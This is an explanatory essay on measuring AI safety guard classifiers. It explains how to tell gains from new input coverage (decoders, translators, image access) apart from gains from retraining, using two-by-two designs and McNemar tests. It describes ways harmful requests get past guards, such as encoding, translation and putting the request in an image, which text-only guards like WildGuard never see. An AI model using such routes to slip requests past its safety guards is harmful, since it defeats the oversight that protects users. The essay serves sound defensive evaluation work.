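# Separating input effects from training effects in evaluations of AI safety classifiers

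## What a guard's score measures and why its cause can be unclear

A guard is a classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI model and can block it. Companies add guards to chatbots, coding assistants and other systems built on large language models because those models do not reliably refuse harmful requests, even though their developers train them to. Free-to-download guards include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. These are language models that their developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to label text safe or unsafe. Probes, another type of guard, are small classifiers that take the protected model's internal activations as input.

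Researchers score guards on collections of harmful and harmless items, and a new guard usually scores higher than the old one. The gain may come from the input, if the new system gives the guard material that the old guard never received or could not read, such as words inside a picture. It may also come from training the weights differently. Some developers make both changes at once and report a single score, which leaves the cause unclear. If the team building the next guard credits the training, it will collect more training data, when a text extractor in front of the old guard might have been enough.

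### Where a refusal can arise

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a fraud. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a setup for its small Russian and English guard in which a request guard classifies the user's latest message before the target, the AI model it protects, generates anything. If the guard classifies the message as unsafe, the system can return a fixed refusal without running the target. Otherwise the target receives the request, and may refuse because of its own safety training. If it answers, a response guard checks the reply before delivery and can still block it. When another company hosts the target, that company's own filter may also return an empty reply, so *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts empty replies as refusals.

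The user gets no help with the fraud in any of these cases and usually cannot tell which part of the system was responsible. The evaluator can. A block puts a fixed text in place of the target's reply, so Zhang and colleagues search the stored replies for exactly that text, count the matches as guard blocks, and leave only the remaining replies to be sorted into refusals and answers. (Guard blocks divided by guard blocks plus the target's own refusals give the guard share, which comes up again with their experiments on images.)

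During an evaluation, a judge, which can be a model or a person, scores responses as harmful or as refusals. The judge isn't part of the deployed system, but the way it scores affects every result that depends on what the replies contain. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected the replies of six target models to 400 harmful requests and had one judge model score them under twelve differently worded instructions. For one target, DeepSeek V3, the share of replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, even though the replies were the same each time. The range was only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1, so the effect varies by target, but results from two papers with different judge instructions can differ by more than the improvement reported for most new guards.

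### What the numbers count

The block rate is the share of items that the guard itself blocks. It is called the hit rate, or recall, on harmful items and the false-alarm rate on harmless ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful items that end in a response judged harmful. It measures the whole system, so it falls when the guard blocks more or the target refuses more. Over-refusal is the share of harmless items that the whole system refuses.

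A guard can raise its block rate without lowering the attack success rate, because blocking a request that the target model would refuse anyway counts fully towards the block rate but prevents no harmful answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, and sampled the target eight times on each to see which ones it would ever answer. Seven guards then screened the same requests, and all seven flagged a larger share of those the target refuses than of those it answers. The most extreme case was Llama Guard 3, which flagged 26% of the indirectly worded requests that the target would have refused and 4% of those it answered.

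Most guards produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a block. This choice, called the operating point, determines both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts, which allows a fair comparison. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 is more common. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested this practice on Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma and found that their F1 scores were highest at thresholds of around 0.1. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct.) A ranking at 0.5 therefore partly reflects how well that threshold suits each guard.

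Operators of real services tend to want very few false alarms, and a guard that performs well at other thresholds can perform badly under that requirement. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The guard's scores were zero or one 99.8% of the time, so there were almost no intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

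A guard's operating point can also shift after the operator sets it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze both probe and threshold, and then swapped the underlying language model for an updated version. In the worst of their 18 main cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. They also tracked AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, so even the probe with the most false alarms could still tell harmful from harmless about as well as before.

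### Four ways to a higher block rate

Input coverage is how much of the payload (the harmful request or content, whatever its form) reaches the guard in a form it can take as input. Oblakov and colleagues describe this limit in their own guard, which classifies the message it receives and so cannot detect a harmful instruction in a retrieved document that is never passed to it. Passing the document to the same guard would increase its coverage without changing its weights.

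A training change is any change to the guard's weights, whether through new data, labels, objective or fine-tuning method. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, each with the label unsafe, and its recall on requests that the target answers went from 24% to 98%. The guard received the same text before and after. Only the weights differed. (Harmless text paid for part of this gain in extra false alarms.)

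Two other changes can be mistaken for either of these. One is a stricter threshold. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and whoever runs the guard decides whether to count it as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 items and ranked them by recall. With "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen3Guard found 46.75% of the harmful items and would have come tenth. With it counted as unsafe, the same guard found 83.97% and came first, but its precision was 20.3 points lower. The paper's counts imply that the share of harmless items it flagged rose from roughly 7% to roughly 46%. Harsh and colleagues defend this trade for safety-critical uses, and an operator may well agree, but the guard had not become any better at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

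Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team that built the guard, publishes scores for both modes, and neither is better in general. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot traffic, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, the order reverses, with 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The reported average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each, according to a note under the table. In either mode alone, the same guard averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard, in the same table. About four points of the 90.0 average therefore come from switching modes between benchmarks, which a deployed guard could not do without information identifying the benchmark.

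A training change can also alter a guard's strictness. Qwen found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples shifted how much the guard tolerated, which changed the labels of borderline items. The report contradicts itself on the direction of this shift in consecutive paragraphs, but it is clear that the ratio matters. A retrained guard with a higher block rate may have learned to recognise more harm, or simply to label items "unsafe" more often.

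A change in the policy text can also look like a training effect. Many guards take written instructions about what counts as unsafe along with the item, and anyone can edit those instructions without changing the weights. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models moderate posts from the social network Bluesky, at first with only a short description of each label. When they added the detailed rules, including exceptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 rose by up to 25%. Someone who saw only the two F1 scores might think the models had been retrained.

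Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, also measured the effect of changing the policy, using models that judge records of AI agents at work. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, between 32% and 71% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Across five models, 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy. But some models also flipped verdicts when they should not have, after rewrites that three human annotators had certified as equivalent. These rewrites flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the identical prompt did, and moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect. Weng and colleagues tested these models as judges, but a guard that takes a written policy as input works the same way, and there is no obvious reason why it would be immune.

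A policy edit is easy to misclassify because it changes the guard's input but not its input coverage. The guard receives the payload exactly as before, and only the definition of harm changes.

### Why harmful items alone cannot settle it

Many test sets contain only harmful items, and a rule that labels everything unsafe would block 100% of them. Oblakov and colleagues held back one test until their guard was final, and all 156 of its requests were attacks. The guard caught 91% of them, but the authors note that an always-unsafe classifier would have scored perfectly. The test also included 71 harmless replies, and the guard flagged 40 of them (56%). The 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate that is suited to small samples, is 44.8% to 67.3%, so bad luck with a few items does not explain the result.

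Adding harmless items to the test does not help much if a guard can still score well on the main metric by flagging everything. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on XSafety, a public benchmark with both harmful and harmless items. The three highest F1 scores were 96.0, 73.0 and 71.7, all from guards that flagged at least 97.5% of the harmless items. The best score among guards that did not flag nearly all the harmless items was 67.5.

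The remedy is to add a benign arm, which repeats an experimental condition on harmless items to show how many false alarms accompany a higher block rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old guard blocks 70% of harmful items with 2% false alarms and a new one blocks 80% with 6%. To tell which guard is better, one can lower the old guard's threshold until it also raises 6% false alarms, then measure its block rate again. If it now blocks 80%, the new guard is only stricter, and changing the old guard's threshold would have achieved the same result. If it blocks 74%, the remaining six points come from better detection. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, applies this rule to every fix it tests, accepting an improvement as genuine only if it lies above the curve produced by moving the threshold alone.

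Oblakov and colleagues added training data in six rounds and changed the training objective once. After each of these seven changes, the guard's recall on disguised harmful requests and its rate of blocking harmless requests in the same disguise rose or fell together.

### Confounding

Two causes are confounded when they change together, so that nobody can tell which one produced the result. Zhang's study of judge instructions includes both a clean design and a confounded one. In the clean design, a single judge model applied all twelve instructions. In the supplementary design, Zhang divided the instructions among three judge models, and GLM-5 received every instruction from the third set of wordings. GLM-5 found 14.2% of replies harmful on average, against 7.9% and 8.6% for the other two judges. GLM-5 may be a harsher judge, but the wording may account for much of the difference, because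 the third set had generally produced higher rates than the others when a different model applied it in the clean design. The supplementary data cannot be used to determine how much of the difference comes from the wording, and Zhang labels the design as partially confounded.

When a new version of a guard differs from its baseline in several respects, the cause of a change in score can be unclear. Oblakov and colleagues found that their trained guard missed 11% of harmful requests on their main Russian test set, while the untrained model it was built on missed 93%. They noted that the prompt and the scoring set-up changed along with the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Few people would doubt that fine-tuning caused most of this 82-point gap, but if the gap were five points, it would be unclear whether fine-tuning or the other changes caused it.

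Machine learning papers often left the cause of a better score unclear before today's guards existed. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists failure to identify the sources of empirical gains as one of four bad habits in the field. Researchers too often propose many changes at once without an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures how much the score drops. Sometimes one change produced the whole gain, but readers come away thinking they need them all. The paper's main example is a study by Melis and colleagues of gains that earlier papers had credited to new network designs. The gains came from better tuning of the training settings, and an almost unmodified design from 1997 beat the newer ones when it was tuned as carefully. Lipton and Steinhardt considered ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding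 a method, and noted that it can require too much compute. For a guard with both new input and new weights, the natural ablation is a two-by-two design, which tests the old and new weights each with the old and new input.

### Same items, and a test for the difference

Each arm should run on the same items, because items differ greatly in difficulty. If the new guard is tested on the easier half of a test set, it will look better whatever its merits. Encoded requests, meaning requests rewritten in a form other than plain language, should have exactly the same wording in every arm. A language model often does the rewriting and may produce a different text each time, so Zhang and colleagues encode each request once and send that text to every arm.

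Shared items also permit a sharper statistical test. McNemar's test, from 1947, sets aside every item on which the two arms agree and looks only at the disagreements. Let *b* be the number of items that only the new guard gets right and *c* the number that only the old guard gets right. If the guards were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sets out in a small worked example. The exact version of the test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least this lopsided in either direction:

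$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

(with *p* capped at 1 when the split is even).

Suppose an old guard blocks 60 of 100 harmful items and a new one blocks 69 of the same items, a net gain of 9. If 12 items improved and 3 got worse, we can compare this split with 15 coin tosses, where each item was equally likely to change in either direction. Of the 32,768 possible outcomes, 576 have three heads or fewer, so *p* = 2 × 576 / 32,768 = 0.035, and chance would rarely produce a split this uneven. If 20 items improved and 11 got worse, the net gain is still 9, but *p* = 0.15, which is not strong enough evidence that the new guard is better. If the two guards had run on separate sets of 100 items, the usual comparison of 60% with 69% would give a *p* of about 0.18. Testing both guards on the same items controls for how hard each item is, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026)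 explains in a comparison of two language models.

When there are many disagreements, an approximate formula works nearly as well as the exact version. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, which will often be the case when guards are compared on a hundred items.

Two models can also get nearly equal totals while disagreeing on many items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists two language models that disagreed on 241 items of one benchmark but finished one item apart. A reader therefore can't check a published gain from the two totals alone, because totals of 60 and 69 are consistent with both the convincing split of 12 and 3 and the unconvincing split of 20 and 11.

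## Systems that add a decoder or translator and also retrain the guard

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, ran a two-by-two comparison of this kind on their own guard, which they developed with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer-service chatbot was receiving more and more malicious prompts. They started from Llama Guard 3, which blocked 81.64% of 1,879 harmful requests in plain language. When they disguised each request in ten ways, it blocked only 57.48% of the resulting 18,790 prompts. For the three disguises that encode the request, the block rates were only 2.55%, 4.84% and 32.73%.

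To raise these rates, Yang and colleagues put a decoder in front of the guard. The decoder checks each message for the three encodings, turns any it recognises back into plain English and passes the result to the guard. This raises the guard's input coverage without changing its weights. They also fine-tuned the guard with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones to add to them. They trained about 4 million new weights, compared with 8 billion in Llama Guard, in 58 minutes on two graphics cards.

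### The four cells

The test set contained 15,032 of the disguised requests. Yang and colleagues ran it through Llama Guard with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. They call the block rate on these requests the defence success rate.

| Guard's weights | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.65% | 76.23% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 92.31% | 94.05% |

(The paper's introduction has 91.67% for LoRA alone and 92.09% for the full system. The figures in the table come from the results section and agree with the gains in the abstract.)

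The decoder's effect depends on which row one looks at. With the original weights it adds 18.58 percentage points, and with the fine-tuned weights it adds 1.74. Fine-tuning likewise adds 34.66 points without the decoder and 17.82 points with it. Both changes together add 36.40 points, well short of the 53.24 that one gets by summing the two separate gains. The shortfall is the interaction. With *Y* for the block rate in each cell:

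$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{decoder}} - Y_{\text{LoRA}} + Y_{\text{neither}} = 94.05 - 76.23 - 92.31 + 57.65 = -16.84$$

If the interaction were zero, each change would have the same effect with or without the other. A positive interaction would mean that each change has a larger effect when the other is present, for example because the guard has learned to recognise a kind of harm that reaches it only through the decoder. Here the interaction is negative because the two changes mostly catch the same requests, and the decoder can't improve the result for a request that the fine-tuned guard already blocks.

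Some of the drop from 18.58 to 1.74 points is a ceiling effect. After fine-tuning, only 7.69% of the requests still got through, so even a perfect decoder could not have added more than 7.69 points. One way to allow for this is to measure the share of remaining misses that the decoder removes, which is 44% with the original weights and 23% with the fine-tuned ones. By this measure there is still overlap, but less than the drop in points suggests.

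### Why the order matters

An ablation can add parts to the plain guard one at a time or remove them from the full system one at a time, and on these data the two procedures give very different results. Adding only the decoder raises the score by 18.58 points and adding only LoRA raises it by 34.66, which together exceed the full system's gain by 16.84. Removing only the decoder lowers the score by 1.74 points and removing only LoRA lowers it by 17.82, which together fall 16.84 short of that gain. The choice of procedure may therefore determine whether a researcher recommends the decoder or drops it.

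Yang and colleagues credit each part with the gain from adding it to the original guard, although they describe the comparison as removing parts from the full system. This leads them to weigh the decoder's delay on one guard against its gain on another. They timed the decoder on the fine-tuned guard, where it adds 37.7 milliseconds to a 333-millisecond check, an increase of 11%. They justify this delay by a gain of 18.58 points, which the decoder achieves only on the original guard. On the fine-tuned guard, the gain is 1.74 points.

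For a single figure per change, one can average its effect over the two possible orders. This average is the two-factor case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it:

$$\text{decoder} = \frac{18.58 + 1.74}{2} = 10.16 \qquad \text{LoRA} = \frac{34.66 + 17.82}{2} = 26.24$$

The two values sum to the full 36.40 points, so by this method fine-tuning accounts for 72% of the gain and the decoder for 28%. The method splits the interaction equally between the two changes, a convention with no support in the data. A team deciding what to do next is better off using the row or column that matches its current guard than the average.

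Computing the interaction and the Shapley values requires all four cells. If Yang and colleagues had left out the guard with LoRA alone, a reader could still work out that the decoder added 18.58 points and that fine-tuning then added 17.82, and would conclude that the two were about equally useful. If they had instead left out the guard with the decoder alone, the reader would credit fine-tuning with 34.66 points and the decoder with 1.74, a ratio of about 20 to 1. In either case, the reader couldn't tell that the other order gives a different answer. With only the cells for neither and both, the two changes are confounded, and the 36.40-point gain can't be divided between them.

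The order of the changes matters much less when one of them has almost no effect. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) tested a guard with and without boundary markers around its input, and with and without retraining. Without retraining, the guard missed 76.8% of attacked items with markers and 75.0% without them. With retraining, it missed about 1% whether or not markers were used.

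### What the fine-tuned guard may have learned

The decoder handles only three of the ten disguises, so nearly all of its effect must come from requests that use those three. These encoded requests make up three tenths of the test set, so a gain of 18.58 points over the whole set is a gain of about 62 points on them. Yang and colleagues also give block rates by disguise for the original guard and the full system. If the decoder has no effect on the other seven disguises, these figures can be used to estimate the block rate on encoded requests for each guard, with and without the decoder. Adding the decoder raises the estimated rate from about 13% to 75% for the original guard, and from about 81% to 87% for the fine-tuned guard.

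The 75% is close to the original guard's 81.64% on plain requests. This is expected, because a decoder can at best restore the plain wording, and an unchanged guard will still miss the requests it misses in plain language.

The 81% is harder to interpret. The fine-tuned guard blocked that share of encoded requests without a decoder, even though its training set had only 94 examples of each disguise. It may have learned to read the encodings. It may also have learned to classify any message in one of these encodings as unsafe, whatever the message contains. Nothing in the training data would have corrected this, since all 940 examples were disguised harmful requests labelled "unsafe".

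Testing harmless prompts in the same encodings would distinguish between these explanations, but the only harmless items in the test are 2,000 plain-language instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. Any gain from fine-tuning is open to the same doubt on the seven disguises that the decoder does not handle, because the guard was given only harmful examples of those too.

Even on plain instructions, fine-tuning raised the number of false alarms. Yang and colleagues do not list false-alarm rates for the four cells, but they report a combined score, Overall Guardrail Performance:

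$$\text{OGP} = \sqrt{\text{block rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

One can solve this for the false-alarm rate, assuming that the score was computed from the block rates in the table above. With the original weights, the scores of 75.88% without the decoder and 87.26% with it imply false-alarm rates of 0.13% and 0.11%, or two or three of the 2,000 harmless prompts. With the fine-tuned weights, the scores of 95.64% and 96.44% imply rates of 0.91% and 1.11%, or roughly 18 and 22 prompts. The decoder therefore added almost no false alarms, while fine-tuning multiplied them by seven or more. A rate of 1% is still low, but the paper does not test the original guard at a threshold that gives the same rate, so some of the gain from fine-tuning may only be extra strictness.

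By the same formula, the 92.09% in the introduction and the reported score of 96.44% would require a false-alarm rate below zero, so the 94.05% in the results section is much more likely to be correct. The figures in the introduction and results section differ by 1.96 points, which is more than the 1.74 points that the decoder adds to the fine-tuned guard. This is a reason not to rely heavily on that small gain.

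The test also favors the fine-tuned weights because Yang and colleagues split the prompts at random within each disguise, so all ten disguises occur in both training and testing. They don't describe keeping the ten versions of a request on the same side of the split. If they drew the 5% training sample separately for each disguise, about 40% of the underlying requests would have appeared in training in at least one form. The decoder has a similar advantage, since the three encodings it can undo are the same three used in the test. The experiment therefore measures how much each change helps against attacks the developers already know, and gives little evidence about new disguises.

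Languages can produce the same shortcut as encodings. If developers treat translation as an attack and translate mainly harmful examples, a guard can learn to associate a language or script with harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this risk and presents a guard for 46 languages that avoids it by training on both safe and unsafe examples in every language.

### Translating the text or training on more languages

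Developers have the same choice with requests in Nepali or Thai, even when the user isn't disguising anything. They can have the system translate incoming text into English for a guard trained on English, or they can train the guard on more languages.

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) used a translator and also retrained the guard. Their system detects a text's language, translates anything that is not English, and passes the translation to a 3-billion-parameter guard that they fine-tuned on about 100,000 labelled texts. They also fine-tuned the translator, extending it from about 50 languages to 132. Fine-tuning the translator changes the guard's input but not its weights, so it counts as a change in coverage even though it involves training.

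The test consisted of 500 model responses and their machine translations into 132 languages. X-Guard's accuracy was 97.20% in English, where the text skips its translator, and 70.38% across the 132 languages. The guard's weights are the same in both cases, so the loss of 27 points must come from translation. Some of the loss could have come from the machine translation that produced the test items, rather than from X-Guard's own translator. Judging by the French results, this is probably the smaller part. Llama Guard 3 classified the same French texts without translating them, and its accuracy fell from 92.40% in English to 87.20% in French, while X-Guard's fell from 97.20% to 70.40%. Upadhayay and Behzadan also traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

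X-Guard led Llama Guard 3 by almost five points in English, but not on average across the seven other languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports. In those languages X-Guard averaged 77.8% and Llama Guard 79.3%, although X-Guard was ahead in four of the seven. X-Guard's English lead may also be inflated, because the same panel of models labelled both its training data and the test items. The comparison can't establish whether translation was the better choice, because the two systems differ in both weights and input.

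In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) instead trained a guard that takes text in any of 100 languages without a translator. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on those languages, and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly the model represents them. From these groups they chose English and 12 other languages with plenty of data, translated an English safety dataset into the 12, and fine-tuned the model on all 13. Over six benchmarks, the larger version had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven languages not used in fine-tuning. Bansal and Mishra point out that these test sets are machine translations, so the scores may not carry over to what people actually write in those languages.

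They also varied the training languages while keeping the input fixed. On six Indian languages, a guard trained on Hindi had an average F1 of 86.26, one trained on Chinese had 82.68, and one trained on both had 87.61. Adding Chinese to Hindi raised F1 on the three benchmarks that contain only harmful requests but lowered it on two of the three that also contain harmless items. A guard that merely flagged more items as harmful would produce much the same pattern, so the 1.35-point gain over Hindi alone may not reflect better detection.

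One comparison in *CREST* holds the weights fixed and changes only the input. Bansal and Mishra ran both versions of their guard on IndicSafe, a collection of safety test items written for Indian languages and cultures, once with the original texts and once with English translations. Translation raised F1 from 80.49 to 83.66 for the smaller version and from 81.8 to 84.89 for the larger one, even though they had trained the guard on Hindi and Tamil.

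The other guards were tested only on the English translations, because most of them do not support the original languages. WalledGuard, which supports only English, scored 88.07 on the translations, 6.3 points above the larger CREST on the original texts. Translation accounts for only part of this lead. Translating the texts raises CREST's score by 3.1 points, and switching from CREST to WalledGuard on the translations adds the other 3.2. The split could differ if the guard were changed first, but calculating it would require WalledGuard's score on the original texts, which was not measured.

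| Guard, test and measure | Original text | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| X-Guard, seven languages, accuracy | missing | 77.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, the same seven languages, accuracy | 79.3% | missing |
| CREST (larger version), IndicSafe, F1 | 81.8 | 84.89 |
| WalledGuard, IndicSafe, F1 | missing | 88.07 |

For a clean comparison of the two routes, a developer would fine-tune one copy of a base model on labelled examples in English and another copy on the same examples in several languages, then run both on the original texts and on the translations. This would give four combinations of training and input. X-Guard covers something like English training with translated input. CREST covers multilingual training with both kinds of input, but its base model, training data and test items differ from X-Guard's. The two systems' scores therefore cannot be put in one table, and neither paper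 includes English training with untranslated input.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of classifiers for toxic comments, comes closer to separating the two effects. For one fixed classifier, translating the comments into English improved AUROC in 12 of 16 languages. The researchers also compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier for the original language. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifier had trained on a different kind of text from the test, but in only three of seven when it had trained on data from the same source as the test. Suitable training data, where it exists, is therefore often more useful than a translator. Most languages have no such data, and for them translation is likely to work better. The benefit of translation grew with its quality and was larger for languages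 with more text on the web.

None of Meta's classifiers had been trained on translations, so the study did not test translating the input and retraining the classifier together. The researchers expect that training on translations would help further. It may, but the DecipherGuard figures are a reason not to expect the combined gain to equal the sum of the separate gains.

Meta also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chat model used as the translator, sometimes refused to translate toxic comments because of its safety training, so the classifier received the refusal instead of the comment. Fine-tuning the model for translation reduced refusals in every language and improved the classifier's AUROC in 11 of 17. An evaluator who didn't count refusals separately would record the untranslated comments as misses by the classifier, even though it never received them.

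## The same request sent as text and as an image

Meta's toxicity classifier could not judge comments that its translator had refused to translate, and a guard that reads only text similarly cannot judge a request sent as an image. Many chatbots accept both images and text, but some of their guards accept only text. If a user uploads a picture of a written request, the chatbot receives the request, but the guard receives only the text typed alongside it. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters with a test that changes only whether the request is sent as text or as an image.

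### The channel test

They took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent each one twice. In the text arm, the request was in the text field and there was no image. In the image arm, the same words appeared in a picture, and the text field held an innocuous placeholder sentence that was the same for all 100 requests. Before the run, they confirmed that the image arm contained 100 pictures and only one distinct text. When a guard misses an encoded request, it may have received the request but failed to understand it. The requests in both arms were in plain language, so encoding can't explain a miss here.

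Three guards screened the text and image versions of each request. GuardReasoner-VL accepts both text and pictures, but WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, so the test software removed the picture before calling them. Each guard either blocked an item or passed it unchanged to the target, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (one that accepts pictures as well as text).

WildGuard blocked all 100 requests sent as text and none of the same requests sent as images. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 as text and none as images, and GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 in both formats. Llama Guard 3's drop was smaller than WildGuard's, but McNemar's test still gives a *p* of about 8 × 10⁻²⁵, with 81 requests changing from blocked to not blocked and none changing the other way.

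Zhang and colleagues compared the number of blocked requests instead of attack success because Qwen3-VL refuses most of these requests on its own. Without any guard, only 3 of the text requests and 6 of the image requests ended in a harmful answer, so a guard could barely lower the attack success rate. They later repeated the test with two other targets, InternVL3 and Pixtral. The two text-only guards blocked the same numbers as before, as expected if a guard's verdict depends only on its own input.

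### What the harmless pictures showed

If the 0% is read as a hit rate, WildGuard seems very bad at judging pictures. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repeated both arms with harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. One set of 100 was ordinary, and the other consisted of difficult cases, which the benchmark's creators selected because they are easy to mistake for harmful requests. The table gives the number of blocks per 100 items.

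| Guard | Sent as | Harmful | Difficult harmless | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

Each text-only guard gave the same verdict on all 300 pictures, from the plainly harmful to the plainly innocent, because its input was the same placeholder every time. A larger sample would therefore not change the result. Normally, one might turn up a few blocks, because 0 blocks in 100 items is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval).

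WildGuard labeled every picture "safe" only because the placeholder is innocuous. If the placeholder had contained a phrase that WildGuard flags, WildGuard would have blocked every picture, harmful or harmless. In either case, its scores for harmful and harmless items are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The 0% is therefore not evidence about how accurately WildGuard classifies the text it does receive.

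A small mistake with the placeholder can hide all this. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a related study by an overlapping team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at first left the written request in the text field of their harmless image items. A text-only guard blocked 74% of those items, and 0% after they removed the text. The 74% would have looked like a false-alarm rate on images, although the guard was still judging text. The team has since added an automatic check that the text field contains what they intended.

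An operator who looks only at over-refusal might also mistake a classifier's inability to read images for better judgment. In the same study, a system with WildGuard in front of the target Qwen2.5-VL refused 79% of difficult harmless requests sent as text and 17% of those sent as pictures. WildGuard blocked none of the pictures, so the 17% consists entirely of the target's own refusals.

The harmless items matter for GuardReasoner-VL too, since a guard that blocked every picture would block at least as many harmful pictures as the 99 it blocked. It blocked only 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless pictures, so it distinguished harmful pictures from harmless ones. Its block rate was 88 points higher for harmful pictures than for ordinary harmless ones, close to the 85-point difference for text. It did much worse on the difficult harmless set, with both text and pictures. An operator who replaced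 WildGuard with it would close the gap for harmful pictures, but false alarms on ordinary harmless pictures would rise from zero to 11%. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating these as general rates, because the harmless results come from one target and the two harmless sets give very different figures.

### Why more text training could not repair this

Write *g*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) = 1 if a guard with weights *w* blocks the input *x*, and 0 if it lets it through. In the image arm, a text-only guard's input is the placeholder *c* for every item. The difference between its block rates on harmful and harmless items is then

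$$D = g_w(c) - g_w(c) = 0$$

for any weights *w*. Developers can add a million labelled examples, change the objective or retrain from scratch, and *D* remains zero as long as the input stays the same. The most that training can do is make the guard flag the placeholder, which amounts to blocking every picture. A lower threshold has the same limitation. (A guard that samples its verdict at random might not give the same answer every time, but its answers still could not track the request.)

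A low block rate on text is a different problem. When Karne worded harmful requests indirectly, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 15% of them, but its AUROC against ordinary prompts was 0.70. The guard received the requests and tended to score them higher than harmless text, but usually not high enough to reach the threshold. Training could build on that difference in scores, and the fine-tuning that helped Qwen3Guard in Karne's study also helped Llama Guard 3.

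A guard that receives an image can still misjudge it. *SingGuard* (2026) tested guards on images with all accompanying text removed. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version of Llama Guard that accepts images, had an F1 of 0.0025 at detecting weapons and 0.1875 at detecting violence. The weapons score is close to WildGuard's zero in the channel test, but Llama Guard 3 Vision received the pixels, so training on labelled images might well have improved its score.

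Differences in training complicate the comparison between GuardReasoner-VL and the two text-only guards. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on 123,000 examples of text, images and the two together, first by having it imitate written-out reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. The model therefore differs from WildGuard in both input and training. WildGuard's own fall from 100 blocks to 0 can be attributed to the change in input, because the weights are the same in both arms. The gap between WildGuard's 0 and GuardReasoner-VL's 99 is confounded, since it could come from the input, the training or both.

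The two-by-two design from the DecipherGuard experiment would separate the two causes. Suppose a developer trained two versions of one guard, with and without labelled pictures, and ran each version with and without access to the picture. Without access, *D* is zero for both versions. The interaction then simplifies to

$$I = D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{access}} - D_{\text{training}} + D_{\text{neither}} = D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{access}}$$

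which is the effect of image training on a guard that can receive images. In other words, all of the benefit of image training depends on access. Unlike in DecipherGuard, training here cannot replace access, and if image training helps at all, the interaction is positive. Zhang and colleagues did not test a guard that accepts pictures but has never trained on them, so it is unclear how many of GuardReasoner-VL's 99 blocks depend on its image training.

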